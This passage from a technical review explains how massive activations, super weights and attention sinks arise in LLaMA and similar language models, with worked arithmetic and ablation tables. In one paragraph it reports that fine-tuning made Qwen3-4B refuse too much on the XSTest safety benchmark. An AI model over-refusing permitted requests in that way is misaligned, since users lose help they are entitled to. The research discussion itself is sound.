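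One eigenvalue can dominate because one weight dominates. Mₖ is a sum with one term for each intermediate entry, 11,008 of them in LLaMA2-7B. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in spike channels a few of the weights Dₖᵢ are abnormally large, and that the matching rows Gᵢ and Uᵢ are almost parallel. Suppose there is just one such entry, with Gᵢ = a·e and Uᵢ = b·e. Its term in the sum is Dₖᵢ · a · b · eeᵀ, a matrix with a single non-zero eigenvalue,

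λ = Dₖᵢ · a · b

The gain is proportional to the super weight Dₖᵢ, so setting that weight to zero removes the gain. A second channel fed by the same intermediate entry has the same direction e, so the two channels spike together, and the ratio of their values is the ratio of their weights from that entry. Consistent with this, researchers see the same few channels spiking together in nearly fixed proportions.

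Researchers dispute how far the account extends beyond LLaMA2-7B. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the check on the gate for first tokens in six models. If s changed nothing, the gate's values before and after s would have a cosine similarity of 1 and a length ratio of 1. The cosine similarity was 0.97 and the length ratio 0.81 in LLaMA2-7B, compared with 0.23 and 0.16 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.30 and 0.12 in the larger QwQ-32B. Mao and colleagues conclude that the approximation holds only in LLaMA2-7B.

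The objection is fair but limited, because the check covers the whole gate vector, including thousands of entries that have nothing to do with the spike. If s shrinks most of those entries but leaves the few that feed the spike channels unchanged, the quadratic formula still works for those channels. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also claimed the details only for LLaMA2-7B and wrote that other models share the general mechanism.

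Massive activations can also form without squaring. In seven-billion-weight models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained, the peak activation was 3,818 with the usual gated block and 3,369 with an older design that has no gate. A purely linear block reached 688, building up gradually over several layers.

### Locating a super weight

Yu and colleagues find a super weight by running the model once, on a single prompt. Let X be the table of values that enter a layer's down-projection, with a row for each token and a column for each intermediate entry, and let W be the down-projection itself. The value that leaves for token i in channel j is

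Yᵢⱼ = Σₖ Xᵢₖ · Wⱼₖ

If an input Xᵢₖ and the weight Wⱼₖ that multiplies it are both far larger than their neighbours, their product dominates the sum, so Yᵢⱼ ≈ Xᵢₖ · Wⱼₖ. Yu and colleagues therefore record the largest value entering and leaving the down-projection in every layer and look for the layer where both jump. The position of the large output gives the channel j, and the position of the large input gives the intermediate entry k. They then set Wⱼₖ to zero and run the model again, repeating the process until the largest activations are much smaller.

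An invented example shows the arithmetic, with three channels and four intermediate entries.

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for the first token | 0.5 | −0.3 | 40 | 0.2 | |
| Weights into channel 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.4 | −3.85 |
| Weights into channel 2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 100.17 |
| Weights into channel 3 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 2.27 |

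The largest input, 40, is in entry 3 and the largest output is in channel 2, so the candidate super weight is the 2.5 at position [2, 3]. It contributes 2.5 × 40 = 100, which is nearly all of the output. The largest weight in the matrix is the 3.0 below it to the right, but that weight is multiplied by an intermediate value of 0.2 and contributes only 0.6. A super weight can therefore matter more than larger weights. The 2.5 weight also contributes little at other tokens. If entry 3 were 0.1, for example, it would add only 0.25.

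Zeroing the 2.5 would cut the output in channel 2 from 100.17 to 0.17. In a real model, Llama-7B, removing the super weight lowered the massive activation by only 75 per cent, so other intermediate entries must supply the remaining quarter.

The directory that Yu and colleagues compiled this way covers nine models. Layers count from 0, so the numbers work directly in the software. The channel comes first in a coordinate such as [3968, 7003]. (One of their captions swaps the two, but the formula and the coordinates agree on this order.)

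| Model | Channel | Intermediate entries, with their layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 3968 | 7003 in layer 2 |
| Llama-13B | 2231 | 2278 and 6939 in layer 2 |
| Llama-30B | 5633 | 12817 and 17439 in layer 3, 14386 in layer 10 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 2533 | 7890 in layer 1 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4743 | 7678 in layer 3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 2070 | 7310 in layer 1 |
| OLMo-1B 0724 | 1764 | 1710 and 8041 in layer 1 |
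| OLMo-7B 0724 | 269 | 7467 in layer 1, 8275 in layer 2, 453 in layer 7, 2300 in layer 24 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 525, 1113 and 1693 | 808 in layer 2, 2723 in layer 4 |

Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in these same channels. Channel 2533 is one of the two spike channels of LLaMA2-7B, and 4743 is one of the two of LLaMA2-13B. The directory has no entry for the other spike channels, 1415 in LLaMA2-7B and 2100 in LLaMA2-13B, probably because one intermediate entry feeds several channels and the search stops once the biggest values have shrunk. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined all the weights leaving entry 7890 in LLaMA2-7B and found nearly all close to zero, with large ones into only a few channels, including 2533.

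Li and colleagues had found entry 7890 with a different method, by looking for intermediate entries whose rows in the gate and the up-projection have exceptionally large norms. They called these entries super neurons. Mao and colleagues worked out which columns of the down-projection a large input would excite, and found the same entry along with a second one, 10411. Three methods picking the same entry out of 11,008 is good evidence that the mechanism is real in this model.

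In every model except Phi-3, all the listed weights write to one channel. OLMo-7B has four, each in a different layer, and all write to channel 269. This is the closest match in the directory to the funnel in the first hub test, though four weights is still few. Yu and colleagues write that super weights always lie in an early layer, but one of OLMo-7B's is in layer 24. The massive activation cannot first appear there, and they do not explain that weight's role.

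Instruction tuning does not change where the super weights are. Yu and colleagues found them at the same coordinates in the base and chat versions of LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B.

### The direction and the channel that trigger the block

Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, studied whole vectors instead of single values. In LLaMA2-7B, first tokens enter the step-up block with an average length of 3.49 and leave it with an average length of 932. A vector is at least as long as its largest entry, so the value of 2,622 that Sun, Chen and colleagues recorded in this model cannot belong to a typical first token. It presumably came from a full stop or line break. Wang and colleagues also collected every vector longer than 500, at all layers, from a thousand passages of Wikipedia text. The average angle between these vectors was 3.1 degrees,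 while two random vectors with 4,096 entries would be close to 90 degrees apart, so the spike tokens' vectors all point in nearly the same direction.

To predict that direction from the weights, they replaced each layer with the matrix that best approximates it when a token can attend only to itself. Any matrix stretches vectors most along one input direction and maps them to a corresponding output direction. These are its leading right and left singular vectors, which is where the term "singular defects" comes from. At the step-up layer, the predicted output direction was within about 6 degrees of the observed one. They also fed the real feed-forward block a unit-length vector along each input singular direction, and only the leading one produced a very large output.

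Almost any token has a large component along this input direction, about 1.5, in first position and a much smaller one in second position. Removing the component just before the block prevented the spike, although the model then produced random text. The direction is a one-dimensional trigger, like the eigenvector e. A matrix cannot reproduce squaring, so Wang and colleagues' method can find the direction but not how steeply the output grows along it.

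Mao and colleagues narrowed the trigger to a single input channel. They fed LLaMA-3.2-1B sequences of five random tokens, to rule out any effect of meaning, and examined the input to the step-up block. In one sequence, the first token had a value of 8.8 in channel 894 and less than 2 in every other channel. The four later tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in channel 894. Mao and colleagues call this channel the massive activation gating channel. The massive activations themselves appear in other channels. The gating channel's value is moderate because RMSNorm has already rescaled the vector.

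Their theory works out what a gated block does when one input channel c has a large value v. The function s then acts as a switch. It passes the intermediate entries where the gate's weight for channel c has the same sign as v and shuts off the others, which leaves

output ≈ v² · Σⱼ αⱼωⱼ

Here ωⱼ is column j of the down-projection, scaled to length 1. For the entries that pass, αⱼ is the product of the gate's weight for channel c, the up-projection's weight for c, and the column's original length. For the other entries, αⱼ is zero. The output is still quadratic, but the formula no longer requires s to be harmless throughout. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, when channel 894 has a large value, entry 1417 accounts for 99.98 per cent of the sum of the squared αⱼ, and its column has the shape of a massive activation. No other input channel concentrates its effect as much.

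They tested the idea on random vectors that contained a few large values. The block produced massive activations when they moved the largest value into channel 894, but not when they moved it into channel 0 or channel 1742. They also found a gating channel in each of five more models, including channel 310 in LLaMA2-7B and channel 1395 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the trigger is a large negative value. The formula λ·d·cos²θ doesn't capture this dependence on sign, because it gives the same output for x and −x. In a real block, s lets only one sign through.

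A further experiment suggests that one channel is not quite the whole trigger. Mao and colleagues ran ten ordinary sentences through LLaMA-3.2-1B and overwrote channel 894 of the first token at the input of the step-up block. With the channel's normal value, the first token received 89 per cent of the attention in the next layer. That share stayed about the same for every replacement value from −2.5 upwards, including zero, and fell to 46 per cent only at −7.5 and below. Yet ordinary tokens with a value near 1 in this channel do not spike. Either other channels of the first token help to open the gate, or a much weaker spike is enough to attract the attention. In QwQ-32B, finding the channel also took some judgement. Several of the channels that differed most between the first and second token were spike channels already present in the stream, and Mao and colleagues had to skip them.

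### Why nearly any first token becomes a spike token

Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each item of a model's vocabulary in first position and counted how many became spike tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 out of 32,000 did. Across seven models the share ranged from 98.4 per cent in the Qwen2.5 models to 99.93 per cent in the Qwen3 models, so the presence of a spike at the first token gives almost no information about which token it is. The few exceptions were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose embeddings (the vectors a model starts from) had barely changed from their initial values. The same items rarely spiked in later positions.

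The first token can attend only to itself, so attention just multiplies its vector by a matrix that is the same for every prompt. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that in the early layers this matrix turns almost any vector towards the trigger direction e. That explains why position matters more than content, but not why the matrix favours e over other directions, which must be a result of training.

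Li and colleagues add a statistical reason. Write Aᵢⱼ for the share of token i's attention that goes to token j. If the value vectors were independent and each had variance σ², their weighted average would have variance

σ² · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ²

The sum of the squared attention weights is 1 when all the weight falls on one token, and 1/n when it is spread evenly over n tokens. The tenth token in a text could thus have a standard deviation about a third of the first token's. Li and colleagues measured the effect in LLaMA2-7B with random tokens, just before the step-up block, and found that the variation dropped sharply after the first position. The next matrix in the attention block preserved the difference. Only the first token's vector then lined up with the gate row of entry 7890.

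They also created the condition artificially. When they prevented the token at position 10 from attending to anything before it, it became a new attention sink. It also became a sink when they multiplied the deviation of its attention output from the average output by a large factor. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not create a sink, so the output vector's length alone was not the cause.

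These interventions are convincing evidence that averaging normally protects later tokens. Variance is a less satisfying explanation, because it measures how much first tokens differ from one another, whereas a trigger with a fixed direction depends on something they have in common. The second intervention cannot settle whether variance or a shared shift is responsible, because it enlarges the token's whole difference from the average, which includes both.

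### Full stops and line breaks

Unlike the first token, a full stop in the middle of a text can attend to earlier tokens, so its massive activation needs a different explanation. The two proposed explanations conflict. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the embeddings of such tokens line up with the learned factors of RMSNorm, which makes their rescaled vectors unusually long. Many early attention heads then put most of the full stop's attention on the full stop itself. The sum of squares in the formula above is therefore close to 1 again, and the token is multiplied by nearly the same fixed matrix as a first token.

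Wang and colleagues had already reported a result that is hard to reconcile with this. They removed every attention block from LLaMA2-7B and fed the model each token in its vocabulary on its own. The vectors for the full stop, the Chinese full stop, the line break and the start-of-text marker were among the five longest after layer 2. These tokens reached the trigger without attention, so they cannot need to attend to themselves to do so. Ordinary words in first position did need the attention block.

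The account by Wang and colleagues also has a gap, because it doesn't explain why only the first full stop or line break in LLaMA2-7B becomes a spike token. A mechanism that ignored the other tokens would treat every full stop alike. Whatever stops the later ones must depend on attention, since only attention passes information from earlier tokens. Perhaps a later full stop attends to the earlier one as well as to itself, and so loses the isolation it needs to become a spike token. Attention would then play a part in both accounts, but neither paper tests this explanation.

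### How late blocks cancel the value

In LLaMA2-7B, the feed-forward block of layer 31 cancels the massive activation. Wang and colleagues derive a condition for this by writing a layer as a map from x to x + Rx, where R is a matrix. If x is a spike vector and the result is close to zero, then Rx ≈ −x, so x is approximately an eigenvector of R with an eigenvalue near −1. At layer 31 they found an eigenvector of R close to the spike direction, with a clearly negative eigenvalue, so the layer shrinks existing spikes and does not create new ones.

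The oversized matrices Mₖ that identify the step-up block also appear in the step-down block, which suggests that the network cancels the spike with a second amplifier of the opposite sign. In several models, attention blocks help cancel the spike, and in Qwen3-14B the last layer's attention block cancels it alone.

The matrices of Wang and colleagues leave out RMSNorm, which rescales the vector before the rest of the block acts on it. A step-down block therefore receives almost the same input from a large spike as from a small one, and subtracts almost the same amount from both. The result is near zero only if training has matched that amount to the size of the spike. The spikes of LLaMA2-7B seem to vary in size, since the first tokens have an average length of 932 and one single value is 2,622, so layer 31 should leave a remainder at some tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues saw the values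 shrink over the last two layers rather than in one step, which would fit, but nobody has checked whether the remainder is the reason.

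## How normalization turns the spike into a fixed signal

In a pre-norm model, RMSNorm rescales each token's vector before it enters a block, so no block receives a value like 2,622. For a spike token, the rescaling discards the size of the spike and pushes the other channels close to zero, leaving nearly the same vector in every text.

### The LLaMA2-7B spike, worked through

LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 channels, two of them spike channels. Over 100 sequences of text, Sun, Chen and colleagues measured averages of 2,556.8 and −1,507.0 for the model's two largest activations. Suppose that the token's other 4,094 channels have a root mean square of 0.5, in line with the standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6 that they found at ordinary positions. The length of the token's vector is then

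√(2,556.8² + 1,507.0² + 4,094 × 0.5²) ≈ 2,968

The last term adds about 1,000 to a sum of 8.8 million, so the two spike channels almost entirely determine the length. RMSNorm divides every channel by length / √4,096 = 2,968 / 64 ≈ 46.4. The table leaves out RMSNorm's learned factors for now, and its last column repeats the calculation with the two spike values set to zero.

| | In the residual stream | After RMSNorm | After RMSNorm, spike zeroed |
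|---|---|---|---|
| Larger spike channel | 2,556.8 | 55.1 | 0 |
| Smaller spike channel | −1,507.0 | −32.5 | 0 |
| An ordinary channel | 0.2 | 0.0043 | 0.40 |
| Length of the whole vector | 2,968 | 64 | 64 |

No rescaled entry can exceed √n, which is 64 here, because one squared entry cannot exceed the sum of all the squares. LLaMA2-70B has 8,192 channels, so its blocks can't receive a value above about 91, even though its activations exceed 15,000. The rescaled vector is also sparse, since the two spike channels hold 99.99 per cent of its squared length.

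The normalized vector is nearly constant because the two spike channels keep nearly the same ratio. Doubling both values also doubles the denominator, so the block receives the same vector. The four largest magnitudes that Sun, Chen and colleagues recorded in one hidden state of LLaMA2-7B were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477.3. They do not list the token for each value, but the values pair up naturally, 2,622 with 1,547 and 802 with 477.3, in ratios of 1.69 and 1.68. The smaller pair gives a vector of length 933, almost exactly the average of 932 that Wang and colleagues measured for first tokens. The larger spike is more than three times the size of the smaller one, but after RMSNorm the magnitudes in the two channels are 55.1 and 32.5 for the larger spike and 55.0 and 32.7 for the smaller.

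The same cancellation probably removes most of the variation between texts. Across the 100 sequences, the two activations had standard deviations of 141.0 and 83.0, each 5.5 per cent of that activation's average. We would expect equal percentages if the two values rise and fall together.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B, the vectors of different spike tokens pointed in different directions before the step-up block but had cosine similarities close to 1 after it. Shi and colleagues found the same for the first token of Qwen3-4B, across several kinds of task and input lengths from about 10 to over 1,000 tokens. Qwen3-4B adds no special start token, so its first token varies between texts, and the constant direction can't come from a constant input.

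A cosine close to 1 doesn't show that two spike tokens have similar ordinary content. Even if their ordinary channels had nothing in common, their cosine would be above 0.999, because the spike channels almost entirely determine it. The ordinary content is still in the residual stream, but normalization shrinks it to about a fiftieth of its size before later blocks receive it.

### Zeroing the spike changes every channel

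Setting the two spike values to zero reduces the denominator from 46.4 to 0.5, so every ordinary value reaches the next block about 93 times larger. The intervention therefore changes all 4,096 numbers that the block receives from that token.

The factor of 93 assumes a root mean square of 0.5. If one ordinary channel held 45.7, the tenth-largest value in the hidden state that Sun, Chen and colleagues measured, the factor would be about 53. At a first token with the smaller spike, it would be about 29, which is still large.

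This makes it harder to explain why models collapse when researchers zero massive activations. The later blocks lose a fixed vector they normally receive, and they get a greatly amplified copy of the token's ordinary content instead. Either change could cause the collapse. Zeroing the two channels while holding the denominator at 46.4 would isolate the loss of the fixed vector, because the ordinary channels would keep their usual small values. Replacing the spike with its average avoids the problem because it leaves both the fixed vector and the denominator almost unchanged.

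The spike's size also matters during training. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes size in the residual stream of pre-norm models as "close to free in the forward direction", but consequential in the backward pass, when training calculates how each weight should change. In the example, a small change to an ordinary channel changes the rescaled value by only 1/46.4 as much, and training corrections that pass back through the block to that channel shrink by the same factor.

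### The learned factors

RMSNorm also multiplies each channel by a learned factor, and Mao and colleagues note that the attention block and the feed-forward block in a layer have separate sets of them. If the factors are small in the spike channels, the result can look quite different from the table above. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that they are very small there. Suppose one channel holds a fraction r of the vector's length, and its learned factor is at most ε times the largest factor, g. It follows that

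length after RMSNorm ≤ g · √n · √(1 − r² + ε²r²)

When ε is less than 1, the right-hand side falls as r rises, so a larger spike gives the block a shorter vector. The paper concludes that the network can use the spike to scale the whole token up or down.

If, hypothetically, the factors were 0.01 in the two spike channels of LLaMA2-7B and 1 everywhere else, the block would receive 0.55 and −0.32 in those channels, and a vector of length 0.9 instead of 64. The vector would be small but not constant, because more than half of its squared length would come from the ordinary channels. Whether the spike works as a fixed signal therefore depends on what the attention block computes from it.

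### Attention to a token that hardly changes

The attention block multiplies the rescaled vector by a matrix to get the token's key. For a spike token, nearly all the terms in that multiplication vanish, which leaves

key ≈ 55.1 · a − 32.5 · b

where a and b are the two rows of weights that belong to the spike channels, with the learned factors included. The weights are fixed and so are the two numbers, so the key is almost the same in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that these keys typically occupy only one or two dimensions, although a key in LLaMA2-7B has 128 entries. This supports the constant reading for that model, whatever its learned factors are. The same argument applies to the value vector.

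Sun, Chen and colleagues examined attention scores before softmax on an exam prompt about machine learning. In LLaMA2-7B, starting in the first layer after the spike appears, the scores between ordinary tokens were mostly negative, while the scores for the two spike tokens were slightly positive. Softmax turns this gap into a large share of the attention for the spike tokens. For example, if 100 ordinary tokens each scored −5 and one spike token scored 1, the spike token would get e¹ / (e¹ + 100·e⁻⁵), or about 80 per cent of the attention.

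Attention concentrates on the tokens where the spikes occur. In LLaMA2-13B, both the spikes and the attention are at the first token. LLaMA2-70B also has spikes at some other tokens, and in a sentence containing a copyright notice for 2024, the first token and the token "2" both drew a lot of attention. This is good evidence that the spikes and the attention are linked, although attention sinks can also form in models trained to have no massive activations.

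A fixed key does not produce a sink in every head. Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute the difference to the queries. In a sink head, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the fixed key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. The paper illustrates this with two-dimensional t-SNE maps of one sink head and one ordinary head. Because t-SNE can distort distances, the maps make the explanation plausible but do not reliably measure how close the queries are to the keys.

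To see what the sink tokens contribute, Sun, Chen and colleagues split the attention output for token k into two sums:

outputₖ = Σ (i in C) pᵢvᵢ + Σ (i not in C) pᵢvᵢ

Here C is the set of spike tokens, pᵢ is the share of token k's attention that goes to token i, and vᵢ is token i's value vector. Sun, Chen and colleagues ran LLaMA2-7B on "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", where C contains "Summer" and the first full stop. The first sum, which covers the tokens in C, was nearly identical for every token k. It was also very similar across four other short prompts at layers 3, 15 and 30. A term that doesn't change with the input is a bias. Standard attention has no such term, and they conclude that the model uses massive activations to create one, which they call an implicit bias.

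The evidence for constant updates comes from heat maps of five short prompts in one model, so it is only suggestive. Su and colleagues also point out that research on massive activations has almost all been on models that use full attention in every layer.

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe the same behaviour differently. They say the first token's value vectors are close to zero, so a head that attends mostly to that token adds almost nothing. The two accounts are compatible, because an update can be both small and constant. Even if the spike token's key and value are constant, the share of attention it takes from other tokens varies, because that share also depends on the query, which comes from an ordinary token. They compared the prompts with the strongest and weakest sinks among 20,000 passages of educational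 web text, and found that the sink's share differed between them in the middle and late layers.

### Compression in the middle layers

In the middle layers of many models, the table of hidden states becomes oddly simple, with most of its squared length along a single direction. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trace this "compression valley" to the massive activations. Their measure uses the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of the table. Each squared singular value is the amount of the table's total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing by the total gives fractions pⱼ, and the entropy is

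H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

The entropy is zero when one direction holds everything and high when many directions share the total.

Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α be the average squared cosine between the first token and the others, weighted by their squared lengths. Then

σ₁² ≥ M + αR, and so p₁ ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R)

σ₁² is the largest total the table can have along any single direction, so it is at least the total along the first token's direction. That total is M from the first token plus αR from the others.

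In the LLaMA2-7B example, M is 8.8 million. An ordinary token with a root mean square of 0.5 has a squared length of 1,024. Even if α is zero, one direction must therefore hold at least 99 per cent of the total in a text of 100 tokens, and at least 90 per cent in a text of 1,000 tokens.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested this on six models, using about 7,500 school mathematics problems. Entropy fell at the layers where the first token's length jumped, and the layer-to-layer changes in entropy and length had a correlation of −0.9. The correlation between the token's length and the share of heads with a sink was weaker, at 0.58. When they removed the first feed-forward block's output for the first token in LLaMA3-8B, entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02, and the share of heads with a sink fell from at least 85 per cent to zero. In a few cases, though, the sinks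 persisted after the compression had gone. Gemma 7B's first token is long from the start, so the model reaches the same imbalance by shrinking the other tokens.

The theorem is correct, and the ablation shows that the spike causes the low entropy. But the entropy is measured on the residual stream before RMSNorm, and each block works on the stream after it. Apart from the learned factors, RMSNorm gives every token the same length, so in a text of 100 tokens the first token supplies only a hundredth of the total, and the theorem then guarantees almost nothing. The low entropy mostly reflects the first token's very long row and does not show that the other 99 tokens have lost any detail.

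Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured how evenly each token spreads its attention over earlier tokens, with higher scores meaning more mixing. The score was 0.7 to 0.75 in the first few layers, then dropped abruptly to between 0.3 and 0.4. On these figures, tokens exchange less information in the layers with a strong spike. This fits poorly with the idea that the spike is a hub, since a hub should increase the exchange between parts.

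They propose that language models work in three phases, first mixing information between tokens, then compressing it, then refining it for the next prediction. They report that simple classifiers trained on hidden states do best between 25 and 75 per cent of the network's depth, while next-word prediction improves most near the end. This fits the proposal, but the classifiers might do well on the middle layers for reasons unrelated to the spike. The ablations can't rule this out because they did not test the classifiers.

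### Loosening the fixed direction

Shi and colleagues see the constant vector as a drawback, because a key that never changes makes attention less responsive to the text. Their method, WeMask, selects the channels with the largest learned factors in the RMSNorm before an attention block. It sets the first token's values in those channels to zero in the block's input and leaves the other tokens unchanged. WeMask can be applied to an already trained model or used during fine-tuning.

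On a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, masking a tenth of the channels without further training raised the average over five question-answering tests from 64.43 to 64.91. The gains on mathematics were mostly within the error ranges. On a set of competition problems, for example, the score rose from 5.9 ± 2.6 to at most 7.6 ± 2.2. The clearest improvement was on XSTest, a safety benchmark on which ordinary fine-tuning had made the model refuse too much. The score rose from 66.2 to 74.0 with 70 per cent of the channels masked, and to 79.8 with all of them masked. For the mathematics and safety tests, the mask covered the first token at one layer only. The best XSTest result therefore required deleting the first token's entire input to one attention block, a much larger change than loosening a direction.

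Their control experiments raise a further doubt. The table gives accuracy on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, and ARC-Challenge, which tests school science, with masking at every layer after the spike appears.

| Channels masked at the first token | PIQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 86.7 |
| 10 per cent, largest learned factors | 80.7 | 87.5 |
| 70 per cent, largest learned factors | 81.0 | 86.3 |
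| All | 49.4 | 29.7 |
| Largest activations (50 per cent for PIQA, 10 for ARC-Challenge) | 49.2 | 29.1 |
| Random (same percentages) | 56.0 | 57.5 |

Masking the largest activations, which by definition removes the spike channels, was as harmful as masking the whole token. But masking the 70 per cent of channels with the largest learned factors did almost no harm. The spike channels are therefore almost certainly among the 30 per cent with the smallest factors, as *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* would predict. If so, WeMask leaves the spike in place and removes some of the token's ordinary content, which should, if anything, make the token's vector more uniform across texts. However, Shi and colleagues show attention maps in which the first token is less dominant under WeMask. That could happen if the small factors in the spike channels let the ordinary channels contribute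 noticeably to the key.

The reported gains are also small, given that Shi and colleagues tried five masking rates and highlighted the best score on each test, which favours the method even if the rate makes no difference. They repeated the tests three times but apparently not the fine-tuning, so the error ranges leave out the variation between training runs. Their results on other models are mixed, although they write that the method reliably improves those too. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, masking without further training lowered all five scores by 0.07 to 0.8 points, and fine-tuning with the mask raised three scores and lowered two. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B with the mask raised its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 2.9 points and changed its other four scores by 0.2 points or less.

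## What happens when the extreme values are zeroed, fixed or restored

WeMask probably leaves the spike in place, so it provides little evidence of what a model would lose without the spike. In 2024, Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this directly by overwriting the massive activations, and Yu and colleagues did so by deleting the weight that produces them.

### Overwriting the activations

Sun and colleagues changed at most four values in LLaMA2-7B and two in LLaMA2-13B, only at the layer where the massive activations first appear. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles (WikiText), web pages (C4) and books (PG-19), and average accuracy on five question sets (BoolQ, PIQA, WinoGrande, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge).

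| Model | Massive activations | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95 |
| | set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75 |
| | set to their mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94 |
| LLaMA2-13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94 |
| | set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50 |
| | set to their mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92 |

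An accuracy of 37 per cent is no better than guessing. Three of the five sets offer two answers and the two ARC sets usually offer four, so random answers would average about 40 per cent. A broken model can score below that if it always gives the same answer and that answer is the less common one.

Perplexity is infinite only if the model gives zero probability to a token that appears in the text. Software also prints "inf" when a number is too large for its format, and the limit in standard 16-bit floating point is 65,504. Either way, LLaMA2-7B did worse than guessing evenly among the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

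As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of activations with an average size close to the median, and performance did not drop. So overwriting a handful of values does not always break the model. But zeroing changes an ordinary value by about 0.2 and the largest spike by more than 2,500. A stricter control would change an ordinary channel of the first token by 2,500, which might well do as much damage.

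Zeroing the spike also enlarges every other entry in the normalized vector, and the later layers almost never received such inputs in training. The collapse therefore shows only that the model needs a value close to the usual one.

### Clamping whole channels

Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, used a much heavier intervention. At every token and layer boundary, he set the three channels with the largest activations to either zero or their median for that layer. If only a few tokens spike, a channel's median is an ordinary value, so both replacements delete the spike. The table gives the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) and the average share of attention that went to the start-of-text marker.

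| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Attention share before | Attention share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.8 | 8.3 | 0.547 | 0.550 |
| Pythia-410M | 3.4 | 9.2 | 0.640 | 0.713 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.2 | 14.1 | 0.675 | 0.049 |

Clamping three random channels raised the loss by at most 0.18. Giving equal probability to each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama-3's vocabulary would produce a loss of about 11.8, so the damaged Llama-3-8B was giving high probability to wrong tokens.

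All three models broke, but only Llama-3-8B lost its attention sink, so losing the sink cannot be the general reason models collapse without their extreme channels. Li attributes the difference to architecture, since Llama-3-8B uses RMSNorm and the two older models use LayerNorm. This is only a reasonable guess, because the comparison includes just one RMSNorm model. Li used only eight sequences of text, and he notes that clamping a whole channel is a stronger intervention than editing single values. Clamping also deletes whatever the channel holds at ordinary tokens, so the damage in GPT-2 and Pythia may have little to do with the spike.

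### What the mean shows

Sun and colleagues replaced the extreme values with their averages over RedPajama, an open collection of training text. Accuracy fell by 0.01 points in LLaMA2-7B and 0.02 in LLaMA2-13B, and perplexity never rose by more than 0.02. The same averages worked on three other collections of text and on five sets of questions, which is the best evidence that the values act as constants.

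Fixing the two largest activations removes little variation, since they vary between texts by only about 5 per cent in LLaMA2-7B and about 1 per cent in LLaMA2-13B, and RMSNorm probably hides most of that. The test therefore cannot show whether later blocks would ignore the variation if there were more of it. This does not matter for the information test, because the size of the spike conveys nothing in either case.

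Sun and colleagues' mean ablation fixed the values of the spikes but not their location. In LLaMA2-7B, the second pair of massive activations occurs at the first full stop or line break, so its position still depended on the text. If later layers used the spike to mark the end of the first sentence, for example, the ablation would have left that marker in place. This can't happen in LLaMA2-13B, where only the first token spikes, and the mean ablation did no harm there either.

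Many models begin every text with the same start-of-text marker. Because the first token can draw only on itself, the marker's whole vector at any given layer, including the spike, is the same in every text and cannot convey anything about the words that follow. Sun and colleagues switched the marker off in these experiments, which made the mean ablation a meaningful test at the first token, since with the marker on it would have replaced the spike with an identical value.

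Sun and colleagues ran a broader version of the test on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Some of Meta's DINOv2 models include four extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. They replaced every register's whole vector, at the output of every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, changed by at most 0.2 points in four models of different sizes. This is a stronger test than fixing a few values once, because it also erases anything about the image that later layers write into the registers.

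### Deleting the weight

Yu and colleagues intervened one step earlier, on the super weight of Llama-7B. They tested the model intact, without the super weight, without 7,000 of the other largest weights, and without the super weight but with the massive activation restored at the layer where it first appears. The first seven rows below give accuracy in per cent, and the last two give perplexity.

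| Test | Intact | No super weight | No 7,000 others | Activation restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 41.81 | 19.80 | 41.47 | 26.60 |
| ARC-Easy | 75.29 | 39.60 | 74.83 | 54.63 |
| HellaSwag | 56.93 | 30.68 | 56.35 | 56.93 |
| Lambada | 73.51 | 0.52 | 69.88 | 12.79 |
| PIQA | 78.67 | 59.90 | 78.51 | 67.95 |
| SciQ | 94.60 | 39.40 | 94.40 | 61.70 |
| Winogrande | 70.01 | 56.12 | 69.14 | 70.01 |
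| Average accuracy | 70.11 | 35.14 | 69.22 | 50.09 |
| WikiText-2 | 5.67 | 1,211.11 | 6.08 | 720.57 |
| C4 | 7.08 | 763.65 | 7.57 | 476.23 |

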